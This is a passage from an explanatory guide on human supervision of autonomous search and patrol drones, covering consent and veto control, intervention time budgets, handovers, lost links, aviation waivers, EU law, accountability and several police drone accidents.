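Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four arrangements in a simulated military surveillance mission. Forty-one people each supervised four drones that flew themselves and photographed possible targets. Someone or something then had to label each target as friendly, enemy or neutral:

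- **Manual:** the participant chose every label.
- **Advice:** the software suggested a label, and the participant still had to select one.
- **Consent:** the software filled in the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the software filled in and confirmed the label, and the participant could change it later.

The last arrangement is level 7 on the ten-level scale, since the software acted first and gave no countdown. Each mission lasted five minutes, and the software mislabelled two targets and missed two others.

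| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| People who chose an unsafe route at the end | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto both led to higher accuracy and lower workload and stress than manual labelling or advice, with no significant difference between consent and veto. Advice hardly helped because people still had to study and label every picture.

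Participants left more of the software's wrong labels uncorrected with a veto than with consent, and also found fewer of the targets it had missed. The missions were too short to cause serious boredom, so these errors could be more common on a long patrol. One participant disliked "not having any control and just reviewing". The counts of unsafe routes are too small to rank the arrangements.

Trust ratings didn't differ significantly. People took the most photographs themselves in the advice condition, which Rebensky and colleagues treat as a sign of distrust. But they removed six people with unusually high or low scores for trust or distrust before the analysis, so we can learn little from the experiment about the people most likely to over-trust a drone.

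The result favours consent when checking takes a moment and the decision can wait. An agency can estimate when a veto is better. Suppose software proposes 100 detours, of which 92 are sensible, and the operator is looking away for 40% of them. If the software needs consent, about 37 sensible detours are late or never happen. If it proceeds unless vetoed, all the sensible ones happen on time, but so do about three bad ones that the consent rule would have given the operator a chance to stop.

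The veto is therefore better if one bad detour does less harm than delaying about 11.5 good ones (92 divided by 8). This break-even point doesn't depend on how often the operator looks away. It assumes that an operator who is looking catches errors equally well either way, but Rebensky and colleagues' results suggest that people catch fewer with a veto.

Real alerts may be much less reliable. If only one alert in 70 is true, as on the strict setting in the moorland example, letting the drone look unless the operator vetoes it would waste 69 minutes, or almost three flights, for one prompt look at the walker. The example rules therefore cap looks made without the operator's approval.

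### An intervention budget

A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. The table gives an example time budget for a simple problem, such as a drone heading for a closed area at 12 metres per second.

| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 3 seconds | 36 m |
| Understand the problem | 4 seconds | 48 m |
| Decide what to do | 2 seconds | 24 m |
| Press the button | 1 second | 12 m |
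| Total | 10 seconds | 120 m |

After the first 120 metres, the drone travels another 6 metres during a half-second link delay and 24 metres while braking at 3 metres per second squared, so it stops after 150 metres. If the operator needs 20 seconds to judge a picture, instead of 4 to understand a simple warning, the time needed to take over rises to 26 seconds. The drone flies 312 metres in that time, not counting the link delay and braking.

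These times are assumptions. A crew should measure its own response times in exercises and plan around the slow ones, because a time limit based on the average will be too short about half the time.

The drone's actions can be sorted into three groups using the budget. If waiting for a person would be dangerous, the drone should act at once and report afterwards. If the action is low-stakes and easy to reverse, the drone can go ahead unless the operator vetoes it, as long as the countdown is longer than the budget. Any other action needs approval, and the crew must choose something safe for the drone to do while it waits.

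| Action | Control | If nobody answers | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving to avoid an aircraft | Report afterwards | The drone swerves | At a combined 60 m/s, the two aircraft close 600 m in ten seconds |
| One-minute look at a warm spot | Veto | The drone looks, up to the cap | A mistake costs one minute of battery |
| Changing the order of two search areas | Veto | The drone changes the order | The crew can change it back |
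| Return on low battery | Veto, until the last safe moment | The drone returns | Waiting uses up the reserve |
| Descending below the agreed height | Approval | The drone hovers at the limit | Branches or people below leave little room for correction |
| Following a person | Approval | The drone continues its search | Nobody can undo the intrusion |
| Ending the search | Approval | The search stays open, even if the drone lands for a new battery | A mistake could cost a life |

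The countdown for a warm spot should be about 30 seconds, instead of the ten in the earlier search rules, to cover the 26 seconds allotted for judging a picture. During that time, the drone can continue along its track and the software can save the picture and position for the operator.

Hovering is usually the safest thing for a drone to do while it waits, but two minutes of waiting would reduce the chance of finding the walker over the open slopes by about 2 percentage points. Hovering can also be dangerous in strong wind, in a helicopter's path or above a fire, and an aeroplane-shaped drone may not be able to hover. For those cases, the crew needs to mark a holding area or landing site before take-off.

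Flying more slowly also gives the operator more time to take over. If the drone must be able to stop within 60 metres of a warning, the same ten-second budget, link delay and braking limit its speed to about 5 metres per second. Software could apply that limit near trees and masts and let the drone fly faster over open moor.

### Alerts that an operator can feel

Better alerts can shorten the first two steps of the budget. *Attune* (2026), a paper on operators' attention, explains that remote robot operators either watch the cameras continuously or respond only to alerts. Relying on alerts is less tiring, but the operator won't hear about problems the software fails to detect.

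*Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) says that such supervision needs clear signs of how confident the software is, alerts that become stronger with urgency, and ways to step in without constant attention. On the moor, a reordered route might appear only on the map, a proposed detour might add a sound, and a drone hovering until it gets approval might also make the operator's vest vibrate.

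Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vibrating vest on 18 people. Participants monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it from about 50 metres away. They used screens alone, the vest alone or both, then reported where the hazards had come from and rated their awareness and workload. For the drone, vibrations on the back of the vest indicated a hazard's direction, and vibrations on the front indicated whether it was above or below.

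With screens alone, participants rated their awareness at 16.0 for the drone and 21.3 for the car, and their workload was about 15% higher for the drone. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, compared with 8 positions around the car, so the drone task was harder in several ways. The vest raised the awareness score for the drone to 21.5, whether or not the screens were on, and did not significantly change workload.

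Oddly, people with no picture felt more aware than people with four camera views. The awareness score adds ratings of understanding and available attention and subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was, so it can rise when a task just feels more manageable. Wang and colleagues analysed these ratings, not whether participants had located the hazards correctly. The vest also vibrated only for real hazards, and participants had practised its signals just before the test.

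The experiment is a good reason to try vibration for urgent alerts, especially when an operator is looking at something else. It doesn't show that a vest makes operators react sooner or can replace the video. A crew can check for faster reactions by timing correct responses with and without the vest, after an hour of ordinary monitoring and with some false alarms included.

### Who may start a handover

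A handover is easiest when the operator chooses the moment. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) tested this at the University of Birmingham with 23 people and a simulated ground robot in a maze. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's sensors, which worsened its automatic driving. In another, they distracted the participant with puzzles about rotated shapes.

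| | Joystick only | Automatic driving only | Operator switches freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 430 seconds | 484 seconds | 414 seconds |
| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 48 | 35 | 41 |

People who could switch between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive were the fastest, and their collisions were as rare as with automatic driving alone. They let the robot drive while they did puzzles and took over when its sensors worked poorly. Switching took more effort than letting the robot drive, and participants described it as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun".

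These participants had trained until they could complete a practice course in every mode, with both kinds of trouble, so they knew what to expect. But a drone operator may not realise that the automation is performing poorly. The robot could also stand still safely while its operator did a puzzle. The experiment supports giving trained operators a free choice of mode, but it doesn't show that they will always notice when they need to switch.

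Chiou and colleagues suggest that software could also start a handover by comparing the robot's actual progress with its expected progress. A drone flying at 8 metres per second should cover 160 metres in 20 seconds. If it covers less than 80 metres, the software could alert the operator and offer control. Chiou and colleagues hadn't yet tested such a system, and they warn that it works only if the party taking over can cope with whatever caused the trouble.

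For a search or patrol drone, sensible rules would be:

- The operator can take control at any time with one action.
- The software can ask the operator to take over, but it keeps the drone safe until the operator accepts.
- The software can take control back without permission only to avoid a collision, enforce a fixed safety limit or respond to a lost link. It announces this immediately.
- The incident commander asks the operator for a change instead of taking the controls, so that two people never steer at once.

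### What to hand over, and what to show

A handover need not include every function. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a design for military drones with separate levels of autonomy for assigning vehicles, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. A rescue operator could likewise take over the camera while the software continues to fly. The screen then has to display "You control the camera", because "Manual mode" could make the operator think that they are flying, or that the drone will still avoid trees when it won't.

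In *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026), one operator could change the goals for the whole team, give one robot a task, or steer it directly. On the moor, these would mean giving the wood a higher priority, sending one drone to the wood, and flying it between the trees with joysticks. Changing the goals is usually the best choice when the drone is flying well but looking in the wrong place, because the operator doesn't have to take on the flying as well.

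The team tested the system in a Swiss quarry on a simulated Moon-prospecting mission. Only four of the five ground robots took part in the final 40-minute run, because water damage had disabled the fifth. By the paper's measure, the robots worked autonomously 86% of the time, yet the operator was busy 78% of the time.

Both figures make sense because one person handled four robots. Steering took 31% of the operator's time and fixing faults took 20%, together about 13% per robot. Watching the robots took another 27%, partly because the missing robot was the one that found rocks automatically. Oberacker and colleagues thought the operator needed more free time to stay attentive during failures. They recommend a second person for steering and an automatically ordered list of the operator's tasks.

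When a drone asks for help, the operator may have been looking at something else for several minutes. The first screen should answer a few questions without any searching through menus:

- Why is the drone asking, and what will it do if nobody answers?
- Where is it, how high above the ground, and what is close to it?
- How long until it must turn back?
- What was it about to do next?
- Which tasks will the operator control, and which will stay automatic?

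Suppose the drone loses its satellite position near the wood. It stops, uses its cameras to hold its place, and sounds an alert. The screen shows "Position lost. Trees 15 m north. Must turn back in 6 minutes. Landing in 60 seconds unless you take control." The operator looks at the video, says aloud which way is clear, and takes the controls. The joysticks start from neutral, so the drone doesn't lurch when control changes.

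If this lasts 15 seconds, it takes up about 1% of the searching time. Handing control back to the software needs the same care, because it may resume a plan that is no longer sensible. The drone should show its next leg and wait for the operator to accept it. Otherwise, if an operator steers around a rescue helicopter and then releases the joysticks, the drone could fly back towards it.

### When the link fails or nobody answers

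A lost link turns every veto into permission, because the operator can't object to a notice that never arrived. The countdown should therefore start only after the control station confirms that the alert is on the screen. If the link drops during the countdown, the drone should cancel the action. (The confirmation proves only that the screen showed the alert, not that anybody read it.)

The crew needs to set the rest of the drone's behaviour before take-off. One possible sequence for the moorland search is:

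| Time since last contact | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 seconds | Continues on its approved route but starts nothing new |
| 3 seconds | Stops and hovers |
| 30 seconds | Climbs to a height that clears the hills and flies home |
| Any time the battery reaches its return limit | Flies home at once, or lands at the nearest marked site if it can't get there |

Drones often lose contact briefly behind ridges, and one that flew home each time would search very little. The commander could allow a drone to fly fixed tracks in a named valley for up to two minutes without contact. It would record video for later review but couldn't make detours, descend or follow anybody. Oberacker and colleagues' robots could also keep working through short disconnections, but working through longer ones is still only planned.

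The return limit has to allow for wind. A drone that flies at 12 metres per second through still air needs just under 3 minutes to return from 2 kilometres away. Against a wind of 6 metres per second, it needs more than 5 and a half minutes. A drone that flew out with the wind behind it and reserved only as much time for the return as the outward flight took would not get home.

If the link works but the operator doesn't respond to an alert, the drone hovers for a minute before flying home. During that minute, it can repeat the alert more loudly after 10 seconds and call a second crew member after 20. The second crew member should have practised this role, because someone who has never seen the control screen will spend most of the minute working out what it shows.

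If the operator regains contact while the drone is flying home, the drone shouldn't automatically resume its search. The operator first needs to check what it did while out of contact, how much battery it has left, and whether the reason for the search has changed.

### Adjusting autonomy from brain activity

Some researchers want the system to detect a struggling or inattentive operator without waiting for a missed alert. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity in the brain through sensors on the scalp. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, describes an experiment that used EEG to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. The switch depended on an engagement index:

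engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta, alpha and theta are the strengths of brain waves in three frequency bands. Beta tends to be stronger when people are alert, and alpha and theta when they are relaxed or drowsy. If beta is 12, alpha 8 and theta 12 (in arbitrary units), the index is 12. If beta falls to 8 while alpha rises to 14 and theta to 18, the index drops to 5. People whose task switched according to the index performed better and reported less workload than the comparison groups.

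That is encouraging for a simple laboratory task, but a low reading doesn't show what kind of help the operator needs. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) warns that automation that responds to workload can reduce the operator's engagement and awareness as well as their workload. The paper favours adjusting alerts according to how well the person is performing, so a calm operator needs a change only if they are missing alerts.

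Giving the drone more freedom when its operator is overloaded is also dangerous, because the operator would switch from approving its actions to vetoing them just when they were least able to use a veto. It would be safer for the drone to do less, such as hovering, returning to a fixed search pattern or saving minor alerts for later, none of which requires closer supervision.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, examines the ethics of drone swarms for STEADFAST, a Dutch project developing them for soldiers and emergency services. The project's research includes adjusting autonomy to the operator's mental state. Longo argues that such systems should be judged by whether they preserve the operator's capacity for moral judgement, as well as by performance. An operator could remain formally responsible while losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with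 it.

Monitoring raises other objections. If the level of autonomy changes with a signal the operator can't see, they may not know whether the drone is waiting for approval or about to act. A model fitted to average readings may be inaccurate for someone who is anxious, takes medication or has unusual brain activity. Staff may find it hard to refuse a sensor their employer wants them to wear, and a record collected for safety could later be used in a performance review or disciplinary case. Longo notes that people change how they work when they expect a later review, so monitoring could affect the decisions it was meant to improve.

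An agency can get much of the benefit of EEG monitoring from information it already has, such as how long the operator takes to answer alerts. If the operator usually answers in 5 seconds but took more than 15 for each of the last three alerts, the software can suggest a break or a second person, and keep the drone's level of autonomy the same until somebody accepts a change. An agency that tests EEG should show the operator every proposed change, delete the readings after the flight, and let people decline the monitoring without losing their place on the crew.

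## Working within the rules and naming who answers for the flight

Aviation law limits how many aircraft one person may control and how far away they may fly, so a crew may not be allowed to run four drones even if it can do so safely. The law is much less specific about who is responsible for what a drone films, whom it follows and what it misses, so each agency has to decide that itself.

### One drone per pilot, unless the FAA grants a waiver

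Most small drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA explains that under these rules, one pilot may fly only one small drone at a time. The pilot or an observer must also be able to see it. The FAA can waive either rule if the applicant shows that other measures keep the flight safe.

Government police, fire and ambulance services have a second route, because they can fly as public aircraft under Part 91, the general rules for flying. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes a fast-track waiver that lets them fly beyond visual line of sight for four years. The FAA now lists 1,600 such waivers. Volunteer fire and rescue teams usually don't qualify, so they have to apply under Part 107, which offers a nearly equivalent waiver.

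About 87% of applicants use a version of the fast-track waiver for drones that stay low or close to obstacles. The crew needs a receiver for the position signals that other aircraft broadcast, but not a system such as radar that also detects aircraft sending no signal. Over open ground, the drone must stay within 200 feet (61 metres) of the ground, and visibility must be at least 3 miles (4.8 kilometres).

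If the moorland search took place in the United States, these limits would let a drone fly parallel tracks at 60 metres with only a metre to spare, but it couldn't use the Norwegian starting height of 100 metres. The height limit is measured from the ground directly below, so a drone that holds 60 metres above its take-off point would break it wherever the ground drops by more than a metre. Mist, which can cause walkers to get lost, could also stop the flight altogether.

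An agency can ask for emergency permission to exceed its limits. Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that FAA staff handle these requests around the clock but urge agencies to register and learn the process before they need it.

In April 2026 the FAA explained how it would use Section 927, a new power to waive any of its regulations. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) lists disaster relief and search and rescue among the infrequent but valuable operations that could qualify for a waiver.

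### What the approvals for several drones allow

The fast-track waiver is written for one pilot per drone, and the FAA considers requests for one pilot to fly several drones case by case. The first such approval for police went to Las Vegas in September 2025, according to Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues* (2026), a sponsored article by the drone manufacturer. The approval lets one pilot supervise up to four Skydio X10 drones. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more police and sheriff's departments followed in March, including those in New York City, San Francisco and Oklahoma City.

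Skydio's *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver* summarises the Las Vegas conditions. DroneXL (2026) points out that the announcement about the other 12 agencies didn't include their conditions. Two FAA documents for private companies show the regulator's requirements in more detail. The *Certificate of Waiver* (FAA, 2026) for Enhanced Patrol LLC allows six drones per pilot, and the *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (FAA, 2026) for Skydio itself allows 20.

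| Holder | Date | Drones per pilot | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas police | September 2025 | 4 | Up to 61 m high, or higher within 15 m of a structure; up to 4.8 km away; visibility of at least 800 m; a parachute for flights over people |
| Enhanced Patrol | 14 January 2026 | 6 | Preplanned waypoint routes inside an electronic boundary; a separate system on each drone for ending the flight safely |
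| 12 police and sheriff's departments | March 2026 | 4 | Not published with the announcement |
| Skydio | 8 July 2026 | 20 | Preplanned routes inside a site's boundary; a parachute; no hovering over bystanders |

The larger numbers of drones apply to more predictable flights. Skydio's 20 drones follow stored routes around a controlled site, although manual flight is allowed when necessary. They may cross over bystanders briefly but can't hover or pass over them repeatedly, so the waiver would be of little use for watching an emergency or following a missing person. It therefore doesn't show that one officer can run 20 police drones, even if a supplier quotes it as evidence.

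A per-pilot ratio can also leave out other staff. Enhanced Patrol's waiver refers to an electronic observer, who must sit in the same operations centre as the pilot and may be the person watching the system that detects other aircraft. An agency should ask for the full crew list along with any ratio.

Skydio describes the process for public-safety agencies as streamlined. In Zoldi's more cautious account of an FAA panel, officials review each system separately and typically settle on about four drones per pilot. They have no standard template because control software differs so much between manufacturers. An applicant has to show that adding aircraft doesn't make a collision or an injury on the ground more likely, and that the pilot can still follow what is happening.

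Skydio bases its case on its software, which can plan routes around buildings, bring back a drone with a low battery, and pause or land the whole fleet with one command. These features reasonably address the risk of collisions, but they don't show that one person can search four videos for a walker. The workload calculations for the moorland search support only two drones per person.

### The proposed rule for routine flights out of sight

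Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight without a separate waiver for each operator. Organisations would instead need a permit, or a certificate for larger or riskier operations.

The proposal replaces the remote pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of all the organisation's flights, and a flight coordinator would oversee particular flights and step in when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate, but the organisation would have to train them and answer for how they work. This fits the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), which describes automation as a way to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions."

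An organisation with a permit for public-interest work could have up to 25 drones in the air. This limit applies to its whole fleet and doesn't restrict how many drones one coordinator watches, so an agency that assigned all 25 to one person could comply and still have a supervision problem.

Moving responsibility to the organisation makes sense because it chooses the software, staffing and fleet size. But the flight coordinator would still be at the controls when something went wrong, so this change alone wouldn't prevent them from being blamed unfairly.

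The final rule is due on 7 December 2026. According to AVweb (2026), the White House office that reviews regulations has had it since 10 July. The FAA published the proposal more than ten months after its own deadline, so the final rule could also be late. Agencies need waivers until the rule takes effect, and the final version may differ from the proposal.

Under one disputed provision, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and a later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions. Whatever the final rule says, a search crew should keep its drones clear of every helicopter, including one that legally has to give way.

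### Human oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, so one drone can carry software in several legal categories. Longo notes that the Act treats AI for emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight. The table applies the Act's categories to tasks a drone system might do. It is a general guide, and a lawyer would need to check the details of a real system.

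| Task | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Avoiding trees or planning a search route | Not a listed high-risk use; aviation law mainly covers the safety of the aircraft |
| Marking a human shape on a thermal picture | Probably not high-risk if the software doesn't identify or profile anyone |
| Deciding which emergency call gets a drone first | Probably high-risk, as emergency dispatch |
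| Ranking casualties for treatment | High-risk |
| Profiling people during a criminal investigation | High-risk |
| Recognising faces live in a public place for the police | Banned, with narrow exceptions that include targeted searches for missing people |

For a high-risk use, Article 14 requires a system designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to over-rely on software. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and retain the logs it controls for at least six months.

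Suppose software ranks emergency calls and sends a drone to the top one after a five-second countdown. If a dispatcher needs 15 seconds to read a call, a cancel button doesn't provide the oversight the Act describes. The agency could lengthen the countdown or require approval. It could also let the drone take off at once and let the dispatcher redirect it, but that protects only callers whose emergencies can wait for the drone to turn round.

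The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. An agency should confirm the current date before it signs a contract, but a system it buys now will probably still be in service when the duties apply.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a different approach in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. At level 1, AI assists a person, for example by highlighting warm spots. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI may decide and act under the person's direction or supervision. At level 3, called advanced automation, the AI acts with little or no supervision. The guidance mainly covers levels 1 and 2.

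These levels are useful for asking a supplier what the operator has to do, but they are too broad to replace a list of decisions. A drone that waits for approval and one that acts unless vetoed could both be at level 2. EU aviation law generally excludes police, firefighting and search-and-rescue flights carried out for a state, unless the state chooses to apply it. Many agencies can therefore use EASA's guidance as a checklist but have no legal duty to follow it.

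Canada's regulations let one pilot fly up to five drones from one control station if the system is designed for it, and require special permission for more. Since November 2025 they have also allowed some lower-risk flights beyond visual line of sight without special permission, if the pilot and the operating organisation both hold the right certificates. A fixed limit on drones per pilot is easier to plan around than a case-by-case decision, but it can't account for how much attention a particular search needs.

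### How blame reaches the person with the least power

After an accident or a failed search, investigators can easily identify the operator, whose name is recorded with the last command. They have more trouble tracing the earlier decisions by engineers and managers that shaped the situation. Longo uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the operator takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

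Everyone further away has a plausible defence. The designers can say they built only an early version, the testers that it met its requirements, and the managers that they followed expert advice. Longo also cites research suggesting that requiring human approval can make this worse by encouraging people to approve automatically and shifting responsibility from institutions to front-line staff.

Suppose a lone operator is checking alerts on the moorland search with the detection software on its sensitive setting. The software raises about 120 alerts in 24 minutes, or one every 12 seconds, and each takes 20 seconds to check properly. If she gave each one the full 20 seconds, she would be about 30 behind by the 74th alert. So she speeds up, and dismisses a picture of the walker after a glance.

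The operator made the mistake, but the manager who chose the sensitive setting for a crew of one had given her 40 minutes of checking to do in 24 minutes. A log entry that reads only "alert 74: dismissed by operator" makes her mistake look like carelessness. A better log also shows the rate of alerts, the time she had for each one and the manager's name.

According to the research Longo draws on, effective oversight requires a person with enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions, so a job title alone is not enough. The operator in this example had the right button and the right intentions, but not enough time to use the information in front of her.

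This doesn't excuse every operator. Someone who dismissed alerts to watch a football match is in a different position from someone who had 12 seconds to do a 20-second job. Longo distinguishes between overload or lack of competence, a culpable breach of the rules, and a reasonable disagreement about what the rules should be. An agency can respond to the first with training or a redesign, to the second with discipline, and to the third by reconsidering the rule.

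Longo's analysis is a selective review of research and doesn't measure how often operators take the blame unfairly. But the mechanism is plausible enough to plan for, and the precautions take little effort.

### Named roles, useful logs and limits on purpose

US waivers already name a responsible person. Under Skydio's 20-drone waiver, that person answers to the FAA for safe operation and must keep lists of pilots and aircraft, training records and signed maintenance logs. However, none of the waiver's 29 special provisions requires a record of why a drone flew over a particular place or what its camera filmed. The fast-track waiver for public agencies requires incident reports but no regular reporting. An agency's own records may therefore be the only way to find out later whether a flight was justified.

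Longo suggests a table that sets out each role's responsibilities and how the person in it is held to account. The version below adapts it to search and patrol and adds what each person must be able to do.

| Role | Answers for | Must be able to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface engineer | Showing clearly what the software doesn't know | Change misleading displays and default settings | Test results and a record of changes |
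| Operator | Watching the flight and stepping in | Stop the drone and refuse an unmanageable workload | Interventions, with the time available for each |
| Incident commander or duty officer | The mission's purpose, area and accepted risks | See and change the plan before take-off | A signed mission order |
| Head of the drone programme | Staffing, training, fleet size and access to footage | Add a second person or ground the fleet | Staffing decisions and audits |

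An agency can test the table by putting a real name in each row and asking that person to do what the third column requires. If the operator can't refuse a four-drone shift without being disciplined, the head of the programme should answer for the workload.

The log should record what happened and the reasons people had at the time. For each important decision, it should include what the screen showed, which software version and settings were in use, how long the operator had to decide, and who approved the action. Software should fill in most of this automatically, because an operator who has to type an explanation for every alert has less time to look at the pictures. After the flight, the operator can add a sentence about anything unusual.

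Somebody also has to read the log. Longo warns that an explanation without a reviewer or a remedy gives only the appearance of accountability. The head of the programme could review every serious incident and ten randomly chosen routine flights a month, and an outside reviewer could handle complaints. If one flight in 20 breaks a rule, a sample of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one violation, so a month without any in the sample is weak evidence of compliance, though a full year is more reassuring.

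Limits on a system's purpose are meant to keep its uses from gradually expanding. Longo gives the example of a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance, and warns that software for finding vulnerable people could be reused to pick out suspicious ones. Each step can look like a small, sensible use of equipment the agency already owns.

On the forest patrol, the stated purpose might be to find smoke, flames and people in immediate danger. If a police officer later asks for a month of footage to see who has been camping there, that is a new purpose. The system should block the request until a named person outside the patrol team approves it on a recorded legal ground. Deleting footage after seven days, unless it shows a relevant event, gives stronger protection because deleted footage can't be reused.

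### Faster help and wider surveillance

Supporters of police drones have good evidence that drones respond quickly. In the Montgomery County trial, drones typically arrived well before patrol officers. As the Fairfax County call showed, a drone can also reveal that a reported weapon is harmless, which may prevent a dangerous confrontation.

Having one pilot supervise four drones helps only when drones would be in the air at the same time. The pilot can then send a second drone to relieve one with a low battery, or answer a new call while the first drone flies home. This limit weakens Skydio's argument that the arrangement lets a programme grow without a matching increase in staff.

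The Nevada Globe's *Eyes Over the Valley* (2026) reports that Las Vegas police flew more than 10,000 drone missions in 2025, or about 27 a day. If each lasted 20 minutes and they started at random, two or more drones would be in the air only about 6% of the time. If the number of missions doubled, as the department thinks it might in 2026, that share would rise to about 18%. Real calls cluster on busy evenings, when a pilot who could fly several drones would help most, but the extra capacity would go unused for much of the day.

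An agency could be tempted to use that capacity for routine patrols. One hour of a pilot's time can now provide four hours of flying instead of one, so staff costs limit surveillance less than they once did. In its article, Skydio already promotes four simultaneous patrols under one pilot for site security.

Nevada law generally requires a warrant before police fly drones over private property, but makes an exception for urgent circumstances. According to The Nevada Globe, lawyers and privacy advocates warn that the exception allows persistent surveillance of people's back gardens.

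Even flights to emergencies film many uninvolved people. Suppose a drone flies 2 kilometres to a call with its camera pointing down at a strip 69 metres wide. In a suburb with 1,000 homes per square kilometre, its camera passes over about 140 homes on the way. At 27 flights a day, that is about 3,800 views of homes, not counting return journeys. The agency can avoid storing nearly all of these views by recording only at the scene.

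Routine police patrols are harder to justify. They film people when no one has called for help. The trials of first-responder drones measured arrivals at emergencies, so they don't show that patrols prevent crime or find people in danger. Longo also distinguishes public acceptance from legitimacy. If residents accept a drone that searches for missing children, that doesn't mean they have agreed to one that circles their street every evening.

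A patrol can still be reasonable if its purpose is narrow and the danger is high, as with fire-spotting in dry weather. The fire service could approve it for one season and publish the route in advance. At the end of the season, the service would report the hours flown, the fires a drone found first, the false alerts about people and every request to reuse the footage. The patrol would then stop unless officials outside the drone programme voted to renew it.

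## Testing whether the operator is in control

What an operator does when something goes wrong is better evidence of control than a stop button or a person watching a screen. An operator in control notices the error, understands it, steps in while that still helps, and can explain afterwards what happened. Most drones have a stop button, and somebody is usually watching a screen, but neither shows that the operator is in control. An agency can also name the person who answers for a flight without knowing whether that person could have changed its course.

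A stop button can cause an accident. DroneDJ's *Police officer accidentally sends a search and rescue drone plummeting* (2021) describes a night search at a pond in West Sussex, England. The police pilot pressed the emergency cutoff without realising it, then activated it while trying to cancel the on-screen prompt. The drone fell 70 feet (21 metres) into the water.

### A return button that did nothing

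On 19 November 2020, police in Poole, England, lost control of a drone even though they had a trained pilot, an observer with a second controller, a wind forecast and a return-to-home button. This account comes from *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

| Time after take-off | What happened | What the pilot's controller showed |
|---|---|---|
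| 24 seconds | One of two batteries disconnected, and the software limited how far the drone could tilt, which cut its top speed | A battery message that included advice to land; the dead battery's charge stayed frozen at 97% |
| 48 seconds | The wind reached 10 m/s | A warning to fly with caution |
| 1 min 11 s | The wind reached the manufacturer's limit of 12 m/s | The same warning |
| 6 min 37 s | The drone was 552 m away and drifting with the wind | The distance growing |
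| 7 min | The drone entered return-to-home mode but made no headway | The drone getting no closer |
| 8 min 28 s | The radio link failed at 806 m | No live data |
| 11 min 17 s | The drone came to rest on a balcony after hitting the wall of the house | No live data |

The pilot noticed the messages but didn't take in the advice to land, possibly because the battery message vanished too quickly. None of the warnings came with a sound. The AAIB considered it reasonable to read "fly with caution" as permission to continue. Once the drone was drifting, he pressed the return button several times. He then followed his force's emergency procedure and switched to sport mode, which cancelled the return and added no speed, because the tilt limit still applied. The manual didn't mention that limit.

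The pilot had more than six and a half minutes between the first warning and the return attempt, which was enough time to act, but he didn't understand what was wrong. Testing his reaction speed would not have revealed this weakness. A better test would have been to show him the messages and ask which ones meant "land now". The force later introduced a two-person battery check and trained its pilots to bring a drone back from 500 metres without video or flight data.

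### An observer watching television

A second police accident shows that having somebody watching may not prevent a collision. In August 2021 a drone flown by York Regional Police was hovering at 400 feet (122 metres) near a Toronto-area airport when a training aeroplane on its final approach hit it. The aeroplane landed safely.

According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A21O0069*, the pilot asked a group of officers for someone to watch the drone, and one agreed. Nobody told that officer that he had to keep it in sight, and he spent much of the flight watching its video on a television. An auditor who checked only whether the flight had an observer could have missed this. Meanwhile, the pilot was flying, filming, monitoring two radios and answering questions. He recalled hearing neither the aeroplane nor its radio calls, and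 the investigators concluded that he was probably overloaded.

An attentive operator may also have no real decision to make. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Software left six, four, two or one of six possible actions available, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. People with a single available action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups, yet they rejected that action only about 3% of the time. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions.

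The people with one option also made the most accurate choices, because in the first nine situations the software always left a correct action available. Approving that option was therefore sensible. The experiment shows that a system can produce good results even when the person contributes almost nothing, but it doesn't show that people overlook bad advice.

### Sorting interventions into hits and misses

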